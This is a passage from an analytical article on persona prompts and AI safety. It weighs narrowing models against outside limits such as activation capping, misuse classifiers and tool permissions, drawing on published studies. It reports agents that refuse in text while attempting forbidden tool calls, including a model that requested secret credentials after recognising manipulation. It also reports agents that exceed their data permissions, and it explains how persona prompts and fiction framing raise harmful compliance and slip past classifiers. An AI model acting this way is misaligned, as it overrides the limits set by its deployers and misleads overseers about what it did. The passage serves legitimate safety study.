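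This supports the idea that later training adds little information, but it doesn't show that a persona prompt can undo that training. A three-sentence prompt is a few hundred bytes, hundreds of times smaller than 151 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that models with only pretraining could need programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best performance, and that post-training shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude. So an ability can be present in the weights even when no short prompt can elicit it. The experiments covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and did not test whether refusal training also prevents short prompts from eliciting harmful abilities.

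Other work disputes that the layer is always thin. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that some training changes refusals more easily than knowledge, but finds no proof that post-training affects only style or leaves the circuits for reasoning untouched. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training went deeper, altering weights in the early layers and changing how models used a text when they answered a question about it. This affected the quality of their judgements. The models' representation of the text fitted the idea of a thin layer better than the models as a whole did.

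If character added late is shallow, developers could try adding it earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports inserting short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents used to pretrain models of up to 3 billion parameters. The paper describes this as installing the wanted persona "among a multitude of other personas", so even this method isn't meant to remove the others. It still made the models more resistant to attack, on average across eight benchmarks, one of which embeds harmful requests in role play. Models that saw the reflections from the start of pretraining followed the written values better than models that saw them only near the end, but the late-exposure models resisted attacks at least as well.

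### Whether real models are mixtures

Wolf and colleagues point out that any distribution over text can be split into components, for instance by the source of the training documents. Their assumption is harder to meet because it also requires a single weight above zero to work for texts of every length.

A model could fail to meet the theorem's condition that a harmful role has a fixed weight above zero. Suppose training gives a model a 99.9% chance of dropping the harmful role at every sentence, regardless of what came before. The role then has a 0.1% chance of supplying the next sentence, whether the prompt is one sentence long or a hundred. Each additional harmful sentence makes the whole run a thousand times less likely, so no fixed weight above zero describes this model, and the theorem doesn't apply. Repeated attempts could still occasionally succeed, but a longer prompt wouldn't make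 success more likely.

Some observations by Marks and colleagues suggest that real assistants are partly like this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, without presenting it as a conversation. The model always changed the subject, whereas a pure predictor of text should have continued the document. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. They also discuss whether post-training adds something like a content filter to an otherwise unchanged simulator. Such a filter would apply to a villain's lines as well as the Assistant's.

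Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the mixture idea more directly. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. If a model is a mixture, the share of the matching component should rise predictably as examples are added. The curve of that rise can be used to estimate how common each behaviour was before the examples and how well the model has learned it. If post-training only changes which role appears by default, it should change the first estimate but not the second.

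Researchers trained small networks on text from five artificial generators, then trained them further on text from only one. A modest amount of further training mainly changed how common each generator's pattern was, not how well the networks had learned it. But preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse outputs, changed what the networks had learned about all five patterns, including the one it was meant to favour. In Llama 3.1 8B, a full-sized model, ordinary instruction training made unsafe behaviours less common at the start, but they still became dominant once the prompt contained enough examples.

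The Llama result is good evidence for the critics' view, at least for this model and long prompts. It does not prove that the model is a mixture, because formulas without that assumption fitted the curves about equally well. In the toy networks, the effect depended on the kind and amount of training. Light refusal training may well leave a role intact, but a narrowing method that changes what the model has learned about the role could have a different result.

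### Whether a prompt can tell the roles apart

The theorem also requires the harmful and well-behaved components to remain distinguishable. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B Chat as a stand-in for the well-behaved component and a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the harmful one. They estimated $\beta$ at about 20, so a typical sentence from the disagreeable copy would multiply the odds by nearly 500 million. At that rate, one sentence would raise even the rarer role in the table above one half.

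In a further test, the original model behaved more like the disagreeable copy as it received more of that copy's text. The measurements implied that about three sentences should be enough to cause the change, which was close to what the team observed. When the system prompt included an instruction to behave well, the change came roughly one sentence later. The theory therefore describes a real model quite well for disagreeableness.

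Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. In the formula, lowering $a$ lengthens the prompt needed, while raising $\beta$ shortens it. If training reduced a role's weight from 1% to one in a hundred million but also multiplied $\beta$ by five, the prompt needed to reach one half would become slightly shorter. Narrowing might also make harmful roles easier to single out, since a villain differs more from a banking assistant than from a general one, but the experiments did not test this.

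These tests differ from ordinary persona prompts. The theorem's prompts are text that the harmful component would itself produce, while a persona prompt usually describes a character from outside. A description might be stronger evidence than a sample of speech because it can name the role outright, or it might be weaker if training has taught the model to treat such descriptions as a reason for caution. The value of $\beta$ for a persona prompt on a narrowed model is unknown, as is the prompt length that would be needed.

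### A role without the knowledge

The role-play account itself implies that a role adds no knowledge. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. When asked to name the champions, it answers France, which won in 2018. It can play a knowledgeable football fan, but only with information from before the final.

This also affects the theorem, which requires the harmful component to behave badly after every prompt. Whether it does depends on how one scores behaviour. A villain who knows no chemistry can still meet the condition if hostility counts as harm, but not if only a working recipe counts, because his recipes are wrong and a longer prompt in the same style will not correct them. For this second kind of harm, $a$ can be effectively zero even though the role is easy to elicit.

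The critics' argument is therefore strongest for tendencies such as cruelty, flattery and dishonesty, which a model can learn from almost any large collection of human text. It is much weaker for harms that require knowledge the developer has removed from the model. If the developer has only trained the model to withhold that knowledge, a change of role may still elicit it.

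## The view that a general model should be restrained from outside

If a narrowed model can still play harmful roles, a deployer might do better to keep one capable general model and limit it from outside. People who hold this view would keep the model close to its usual character, check the requests it receives and the answers it gives, and control what it can do with other software. A bank's support assistant could then run on the same weights as a coding tool or a tutor, with different limits for each.

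One argument for restraining a general model from outside, rather than narrowing it, is that a model needs general understanding to recognise a disguised request. Suppose a customer tells a bank's assistant that she is writing a crime novel and asks how her villain would hide the source of a deposit. The question is about banking, so a model that can only tell whether a request is about banking would let it through. To recognise the problem, the model has to know something about money laundering and how people use fiction as cover. The argument is weaker for requests outside the bank's business. A narrow model can turn away a question about nerve agents because it isn't about banking, without working out why the user wants to know.

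Another argument is that products built on one general model are easier to test than separate narrowed models. A developer who makes fifty narrowed variants has to test them all or release some with less testing, whereas much of what it learns about one product carries over to others with the same weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on one model, in June 2026, it ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly. But products with the same weights also share the same flaws, and they don't always behave alike. In a study of tool use described below, changing only the system prompt moved one model's rate of safe behaviour by 57 points.

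### Keeping the model near its default character

*The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, offers a way to restrain a model's character while it runs. At each layer, a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers looked for a direction in this space that leads from other characters towards the default Assistant. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the direction as follows:

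1. With the help of another model, they drew up 275 roles, such as editor, gamer and oracle. They also prepared five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
2. The model under study answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model marked how fully each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that weren't.
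3. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over all the tokens of the remaining answers.
4. They did the same for the default Assistant, using the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average of the default Assistant.

The result is the Assistant Axis. The researchers also used a standard statistical procedure to find the main way the roles differ, without specifying where the Assistant was. This produced a similar direction in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and sea monsters towards the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the edge of the first group.

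A projection on the axis is a number that measures how far the model's activity extends in the Assistant's direction. A high projection means the model is acting much like its default self, and a low one means it has largely taken on another role. The projection does not measure harm directly. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. In one test, the model played a role while answering an innocent question and then received a harmful question. Lower projections during the first answer were moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.52) with more harmful second answers. When the first answer was near the Assistant's end of the axis, the second was very rarely harmful.

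Activation capping uses this number to hold the model in place. Despite the name, it sets a floor:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at one layer, $v$ is the axis (taken to have length 1), $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the projection and $\tau$ is the threshold. Suppose the activity had only two dimensions, the axis were $(1,0)$ and the threshold were 3. Activity of $(5,4)$ has a projection of 5, which is above the threshold, so the formula doesn't change it. Activity of $(1,4)$ has a projection of 1, so the formula raises it to $(3,4)$. The second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, stays the same.

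To choose the threshold, the researchers collected the projections of 912,000 answers, some from the default Assistant and some in character, and tried four percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving abilities. They say it is near the default Assistant's own average, so the cap probably changes some ordinary answers slightly too, which makes the tests of ability important. Capping a single layer did little, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each network.

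The main test directly measured the effect of persona prompts, although on general models. It paired personas chosen to comply with harmful requests with questions from 44 categories of harm, making 1,100 pairs. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs. The rate was between 0.5% and 4.5% for the questions alone, so the personas raised it by more than 60 percentage points in every model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, and their combined performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall.

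This is a large improvement with almost no loss of ability, but much of the persona effect remains. A 60% cut from those starting rates would still leave harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third of the requests. The researchers used these same tests to pick the layers and the threshold, so the results may slightly overstate the method's benefit. They did not cap Gemma, and none of the models was at the frontier or used extended reasoning. They also doubt that a single linear direction captures everything about the Assistant.

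A capped model can still play a part. In one conversation, a user cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and the capped model accepted the role but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. This suits a deployer who wants harmless personas to keep working. Unlike the cuts that Rauba and colleagues made to a model's matrices, capping restrains the character and leaves the knowledge available to whatever character is speaking.

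A deployment's subject also affects how much restraint the model needs. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the Assistant without any capping. They drifted from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, even though no user had asked for a persona. The user's latest message predicted quite well how close the model was to the Assistant. A coding assistant may therefore rarely drift from its default character in ordinary use, but one message can be enough for a user who wants to change it.

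### Classifiers for requests and answers

An outside filter can be a classifier, here meaning a separate model that detects misuse. Its advantage against persona prompts is that it isn't playing the role. If a user casts the main model as a rogue chemist and gets a recipe, a classifier that checks the answer can still detect the recipe. The persona can help the user only if it also makes the request or the answer look innocent to the classifier.

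Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When they flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. In a test by an outside partner, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Outside testers who were offered a reward spent over 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

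These results suggest that classifiers can make simple attacks very unreliable, at least on the topics they cover. The announcement includes no separate figure for persona prompts and no comparison of Fable with a narrowed model.

However, classifiers also catch harmless requests. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including legitimate ones. In August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. A developer can retune an outside limit in this way within weeks and without changing the main model, whereas biology removed from the weights would have to be put back. But a mistaken adjustment can expose the full capability just as quickly.

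### Permissions for tools

Many deployed models are agents, meaning they can act through tools such as databases and payment services. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and the details, and the surrounding software carries out the call or rejects it. If the deployer hasn't given the agent access to a payment service, the agent cannot pay anyone, whatever role it plays. A user might convince it that it is the bank's chairman, and it might announce that it has sent the money, but the software would not make the payment.

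This is a firmer limit than a refusal because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It also matters because refusals in text are a poor guide to what an agent does. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models in February 2026 on simulated jobs in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each job came with four or five mock tools, some of which gave access to sensitive data. For each job, they wrote seven scenarios in which a user sought forbidden data and two in which the request was legitimate. They varied the system prompt, the wording of the request and whether software monitored or blocked the tool calls. They repeated every combination three times, which produced 17,420 usable runs.

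A run counted as a gap between words and actions if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final text refused and contained no private data. Even when the system prompt told models to check that each action was authorised, 219 of the roughly 4,500 runs with forbidden requests (about 5%) showed this gap, including at least one from each of the six models.

| Model, with a cautionary system prompt | No forbidden call | Refused in text but attempted a forbidden call | Other forbidden attempts |
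|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 6% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57% | 5% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 7% | 55% |

Most forbidden attempts therefore came without an effective refusal in the text. But a model that refused could still have attempted a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%).

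Calling some of these failures a "gap" may overstate them. The tools ran before the model wrote its final reply, so a model could have fetched the data, recognised that it was private and declined to pass it on, though in a real deployment the query would still have reached the database. Claude's results in the table also look better than they should because it often made no tool calls (74% of runs with an ordinary system prompt). Among runs in which a model did use a tool, only 11% to 24% of each model's runs avoided a forbidden call.

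Two of the seven scenarios used persona prompts, but Cartagena and Teixeira give no separate rates for them, so readers cannot calculate a persona effect from the published figures. In one run, a user tried to give Claude a persona that ignored security rules. In its reasoning, Claude identified the attempt as manipulation and decided not to play the part. It then requested four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if it lacked permission, which they did. So a general model can recognize manipulation, consistent with the argument from general understanding, and still take the harmful action. The deployer in this case also needed the permission check.

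With an ordinary system prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs in which private data from a forbidden attempt appeared in the answer by between 6 percentage points (Claude) and 31 (GLM). Models attempted forbidden calls about as often with blocking as without it, although the experiment could have missed a drop of up to about 10 points. Blocking did not stop every leak. GLM's leak rate averaged 57% across the runs with and without blocking, so a 31-point drop can't have brought it to zero.

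Withholding a tool is different from writing rules for its use. An agent with no payment service can't pay anyone, but an agent allowed to pay only certain people depends on somebody writing the rules correctly. Cartagena and Teixeira judged each tool call separately, and they cite other research in which calls that looked harmless individually combined into a harmful sequence in over 90% of attacks.

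Evidence from ordinary use points to the same difficulty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited agents on 210 tasks with no malicious user, in areas such as finance, healthcare and office work. They scored how well each agent kept to its permissions, from 0 to 1, separately for the tools it chose and for the files or records it opened. All ten combinations of model and surrounding software scored lower on files and records than on tools. Claude Opus 4.6 in a framework called OpenClaw, for example, scored 0.39 for tools and 0.17 for files and records. The agents tended to pick a reasonable tool but apply it to the wrong customer's data.

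The surrounding software also affected the scores. The same Claude model averaged 0.34 across the permission scores in OpenClaw and 0.43 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own software for coding agents. ChatGPT-5.4 averaged 0.53 in OpenClaw but only 0.34 in OpenAI's Codex. Liu and colleagues did not test personas, and their audit recorded violations without preventing them. But their results suggest that a bank should use the software that runs an agent's tool calls to limit the agent to the records of the customer who has logged in. If the bank only restricted the agent to a list of approved tools, a persuasive persona could still get it to open every other customer's records.

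### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic applies much of this view to its current top models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 November, describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the technical documentation, likewise describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference. Anthropic used the same arrangement for the first pair in June, which its documentation called "two configurations" of one model (Anthropic, 2026).

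According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. The classifier works a little like the allocator in Rauba and colleagues' scheme, since it determines how much capability each request can reach. Answers to flagged requests are limited by the weaker model's knowledge and refusals. Full access depends on an organisation's verified status, which a persona prompt can't supply.

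The safeguards seem to reduce performance on other tasks only slightly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Outside limits can also speed up a release. Anthropic first gave only a handful of organisations access to a model of this class, because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

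The case shows that a developer can serve very different users from one set of weights while keeping nearly all of the model's general ability. Anthropic has not published a comparison with a version of the model that lacks the restricted knowledge, so the case does not establish that this approach is safer than narrowing.

### The capability behind the limits

Critics object that everything the limits block is still in the weights. Fable, for example, runs on the same weights as Mythos 5.2, which scored 89.6% at rediscovering known software vulnerabilities on Anthropic's tests. A user who gets past Fable's classifiers could therefore reach an ability that a suitably narrowed model wouldn't have. Anyone running stolen or published weights can also leave out the classifiers, the capping and the permission checks. Removing abilities from the weights would still protect against such a person,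 at least until further training restored them.

Defenders reply that no single layer has to stop every attack if there are several layers. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale, and it keeps these models' traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose.

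Invented figures show how this can work. Suppose a persona prompt draws a harmful draft from the model in 30% of attempts, and a classifier misses 5% of such drafts. The user then receives a harmful answer in 1.5% of attempts. That sounds low, but over a hundred independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 78%. Now suppose the company closes the account the first time the classifier catches a harmful draft. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1.5% and ends the account with a probability of 28.5%, so the chance of a success before the account closes is

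$$\frac{1.5}{1.5+28.5}=5\%$$

however many attempts the user plans to make. Detection takes away most of the advantage of persistence. Real companies can't be quite this strict, because classifiers also flag innocent customers, and a determined attacker can open new accounts.

The calculation's weakest assumption is about the classifier. A persona prompt may get past the model by making the request look like fiction or professional work, and the same disguise may help the draft get past the classifier. If the classifier misses half of those drafts, the success rate per attempt rises from 1.5% to 15%, and the chance of a success before the account closes rises from 5% to 50%. Developers therefore have to test the layers together on the same persona prompts, because testing each layer separately can make the system look safer than it is.

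Layers also help only where they cover the same harm. Fable 5's new classifiers screen for dangerous science, cyberattacks and attempts to copy the model, and tool permissions limit the actions it can take. Neither prevents a support assistant that a user has cast as a bully from insulting whoever writes the next message. Of the outside limits described here, only activation capping applies to that kind of harm, and in its main test it left much of the persona effect in place.

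## Which harms need knowledge and which need only willingness

A customer support assistant told to play a bully can do harm with ordinary language, but to do harm as a rogue chemist it also needs to know chemistry. Supporters of narrowing are mostly thinking of harms that require such knowledge, while critics are mostly thinking of harms like bullying. The dispute therefore depends partly on what persona prompts change in a model, and on whether playing a role can give it an ability it otherwise lacks. Researchers have measured this on general models, so any conclusion about narrowed ones is an inference.

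### What persona prompts change

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues published the best-known early measurements in *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (2023). In March 2023 they gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 90 personas, mostly historical figures, and asked it for comments, usually negative ones, about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1. They also recorded how often the model answered instead of declining.

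| Persona | Toxicity | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 0.96 |

(The paper's text gives the last response rate as 0.97.) The toxicity scores are higher than those of a typical answer, because the team kept only the most toxic of five answers to each request. Still, the "bad person" persona removed nearly all the refusals.

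Later that year, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, found a much smaller effect in GPT-4. They wrote 20 requests for insults aimed at nobody in particular. The answers had an average toxicity score of 0.543 without a role and 0.581 when the model played fictional characters who use abusive language. On ten ordinary requests, the scores were 0.104 and 0.126. Five randomly chosen roles lowered the score for insults to 0.387. The team concluded that the content of a request matters more than the role.

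The two results can be reconciled because GPT-4 answered all 20 insult requests without any role, so a persona had no refusals to remove, whereas GPT-3.5 had declined most of the requests from Deshpande's team. GPT-4 did refuse to insult identifiable groups. A persona might have made more difference to those requests, but the role tests did not include them.

Both models are long out of date, but newer ones show large effects too. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts of about 50 words each for 25 personalities and tested them on about 380 harmful requests. Another model classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for three of the personalities.

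| Model | Neutral | Careless | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 41% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4% | 47% | 48% |

The neutral prompt described a balanced, helpful assistant, so the differences from it approximate the persona effect. The careless personality is the most informative because its description mentions sloppiness and impulsiveness but no malice and nothing technical. It still raised the rate of unsafe answers more than tenfold in three of the four models. The description cannot have taught those models anything about weapons or malware, so it must have made them more willing to use what they already knew.

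The classifier did not check whether the instructions would work, so these rates measure willingness and are little evidence of competence. Averaged over all the personalities, Llama gave unsafe answers to 25% of requests about cyberattacks but only 7% of requests for prejudiced or hateful text. A model of this size can write a hateful sentence, so the lower figure must reflect reluctance.

Personas also change the values a model expresses. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored low on care and fairness in a moral questionnaire while playing toxic characters.

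A persona's effect can fade during a conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the roles of eight fictional characters. At first, the models followed more harmful requests in character than without a persona, and also refused more harmless ones. Over conversations of more than 100 rounds, they refused more harmful requests and came to resemble the default model. The personas faded faster when the user set ordinary tasks than when the user interviewed the character. Single-message tests therefore probably measure a persona's effect near its strongest. A user could presumably restore the persona by describing it again, but the study did not test this.

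### Whether a role adds ability

If playing a role could add ability, a model told that it is an expert should know more. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested this with nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The largest Llama model did best, with significant gains on 37% of tasks for one type of expert. But irrelevant details in the prompt, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower a model's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Such details can't remove a model's knowledge, so a drop like that shows how much a prompt can affect a model's use of the knowledge it has.

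Two studies from 2026 tested expert personas on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason found that a very short persona description lowered the score from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues found a small gain in a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, from 84.1% to 85.6%, and essentially no change in the much smaller Qwen3-4B. They argue that a role helps only if the model already has an accurate idea of the role and its field. In anatomy, one of the small model's weak subjects, the persona lowered its score by 9%. A richer description of the expert reduced the loss to 4% but never produced a gain.

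These shifts of a few points suggest that an expert role can make a model use its knowledge slightly better or worse. They are not evidence that a role supplies facts the model lacks. The tests used ordinary exam questions and unaltered models, so they don't show whether a role could bring back knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed.

Hu and colleagues also report a case in which training had removed a tendency. A persona devoted to safety raised the refusal rate on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. The team then tested models further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. That training data contained no refusals, and the models refused nothing under any of the personas. Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona can amplify only behaviour that survived training. This is some evidence against the critics of narrowing, who expect tendencies to outlast later training.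 But developers add the tendency to refuse late in training, and cruelty learned from billions of documents may be harder to erase.

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also tested what a role can draw out, by having leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model deducted points whenever a performance contradicted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene between two scheming rulers, GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats.

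The paper attributes the decline to safety training, which discourages deceit and selfishness. Its breakdown by trait supports this only weakly. Performances lost an average of 3.41 points for negative traits and 3.16 for positive ones, and among villains, they lost more for loyalty than for manipulativeness. Villains made up under 3% of the portrayals in the collection the test drew on. If they are similarly rare in training text, the models may do worse simply because they had fewer examples to learn from.

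*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) helps to separate these explanations. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew substantially during the alignment training that follows ordinary fine-tuning. A different method of choosing words while the model writes, with no retraining, then narrowed the gap significantly. So the models had much of the skill all along, and training had held it back. (Training a model on villains' dialogue could add to the skill, because it changes the weights.)

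A model can also play a villain badly and still cause harm. Claude played scheming rulers unconvincingly because it made them abusive, and abuse from a support assistant is itself harmful. A model could also play a poisoner unconvincingly and still name a poison that works.

### The factors behind elicited harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) borrows a method from safety engineering that describes risk by the probability of a violation and the severity of its consequences. For persona prompts, it helps to split the probability into three parts. The expected harm from one attempt is then

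$$H = a \times c \times k \times s$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the model adopts the role, $c$ is the probability that it complies with the request once in the role, $k$ is the probability that a compliant answer is competent enough to do damage, and $s$ is the severity of that damage.

In two invented cases, a model adopts the requested persona 80% of the time and then complies with half the requests. The first user wants instructions for making a toxin, and the second wants insults to send to a classmate. Narrowing removes most of the model's knowledge of chemistry but hardly affects its command of ordinary language.

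| Invented case | Model | Adopts role | Complies | Competent | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | General | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Toxin | Narrowed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8% |
| Insults | General | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 39.6% |
| Insults | Narrowed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 38.8% |

Narrowing the model makes working toxin instructions 25 times rarer but reduces insults by only 2%. The narrowed model complies with the toxin request as often as before, but only one in fifty of its recipes is correct, and it is hard for someone who doesn't already know the chemistry to tell which one.

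The calculation assumes that narrowing leaves compliance unchanged. Narrowing might raise compliance, because a model that knows less chemistry may fail to recognise a disguised request for a toxin. But even if the narrowed model complied every time, its rate of working instructions would be 1.6%, 12.5 times lower than the general model's. In this example, the large loss of competence therefore outweighs any loss of judgement, though a smaller loss of competence might not.

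The same factors determine the persona effect. Let $c_0$ be the probability that the model complies without a persona, and suppose that a model which doesn't adopt the role behaves as if nobody had offered it one. The harm rate is $c_0k$ without the persona and $ack+(1-a)c_0k$ with it. The difference is

$$\text{persona effect} = a\,k\,(c-c_0)$$

Competence, $k$, multiplies the whole expression, so if narrowing makes $k$ 25 times smaller, the total harm and the persona effect both become 25 times smaller. This assumes the model is equally competent in and out of the role, which the expert-persona results roughly support.

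Training a model to refuse targets compliance instead, and can reduce harm both with and without a persona while widening the gap between the two. For example, if it lowers compliance from 20% to zero without a persona but only from 50% to 45% with one, the gap grows from 30 points to 45.

### Sorting the harms

The sorting below follows from this decomposition and is an argument, since none of the studies above tested narrowed models.

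| Harm | What the model needs | What narrowing can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Ordinary language | Willingness |
| Manipulation | Social skill | Competence, if the job doesn't need the skill |
| Dangerous instructions | Specialist knowledge | Competence |
| Bad professional advice | A confident manner | Willingness |
| Harmful actions | Access to tools, sometimes specialist skill | Competence, for the harder actions |

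Dangerous instructions are the best case for narrowing a model's scope. They require specialised knowledge, and an answer with one crucial error may be worthless. Most deployments don't use that knowledge, and the main exceptions are jobs such as vaccine research.

Abuse requires willingness but little knowledge, since a model that can write a polite refusal has nearly all the language it needs for a rude one. Narrowing can still help by making the model less willing, for example by training it to decline everything outside banking, but this works only if the model still follows that training when prompted with a persona.

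Professional advice, such as medical advice, does harm when it is wrong, whereas a toxin recipe has to be right to do harm. Removing a model's professional knowledge therefore makes the harm from bad advice worse unless the model also becomes less willing to answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model playing a doctor gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers. A banking model that has lost its medical knowledge might play the same doctor just as confidently and be dangerously wrong in 40%. An expert role may add to the danger even in a general model, because a patient would notice an improvement in style more easily than a loss of accuracy. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, expert personas raised the scores for writing and for answers on science, largely through better format and tone, but lowered accuracy on the exam.

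Some harmful actions, such as breaking into a well-defended server, require specialist skill, which narrowing could remove from a model that schedules appointments. Others require almost none, such as deleting a calendar, which the scheduling model has to be able to do. Tool permissions are a more natural way to limit these simple actions.

Manipulation is harder to classify. Some of it depends on facts, such as how a particular investment fraud works, and narrowing a model can remove those. But most of it depends on judging what a person wants or fears and choosing words accordingly. A model that only extracts dates from invoices can do without that skill, but almost any model that talks to the public needs some of it.

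### A narrow model for counselling

A counselling bot is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose a developer narrows a model to supporting people through relationship troubles. The model loses its knowledge of chemistry, programming and financial markets, but it must still be able to recognise that a client is ashamed, infer what the client is avoiding, and suggest a next step in words the client will accept.

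A manipulator uses the same abilities as a counsellor. A user might cast a counselling bot as a controlling husband and ask for messages that would make his wife feel guilty about seeing her friends. The request is about a relationship, so it falls within the bot's subject. The bot has the skill to write the messages, and further training on counselling may even have improved that skill. A manipulator differs from a counsellor in whose interests he serves, which is a tendency that a persona prompt can change directly.

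The villain results are only slightly reassuring. A safety-trained model might turn the husband's subtle pressure into crude threats, which his wife would recognise more easily. But GLM-4.6 handled a similar kind of scheming fairly well, and the skill that alignment training suppresses can apparently be recovered without retraining. The general models in *The Assistant Axis* also drifted from their default character in conversations like therapy, even without a persona prompt.

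Narrowing would still make the harm this bot could do less severe and leave it fewer ways to do it. If a prompt cast it as a fraudster, it could win a client's trust but would have little knowledge of how to set up the fraud. It could still make someone feel guilty or dependent, because the developer couldn't remove that ability and still have a counsellor. Preventing that harm depends on the bot being unwilling to do it, or on someone outside the conversation checking what it writes.

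## Refusing out-of-scope requests by system prompt and by training

Like a counselling bot, a talking toy has to converse, so its maker can't remove that ability. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of several AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The worst performer was Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran by default on GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. Owners could switch it to another company's model through a web page, so the bear's character and limits probably came from instructions or filters around the model, not changes to its weights.

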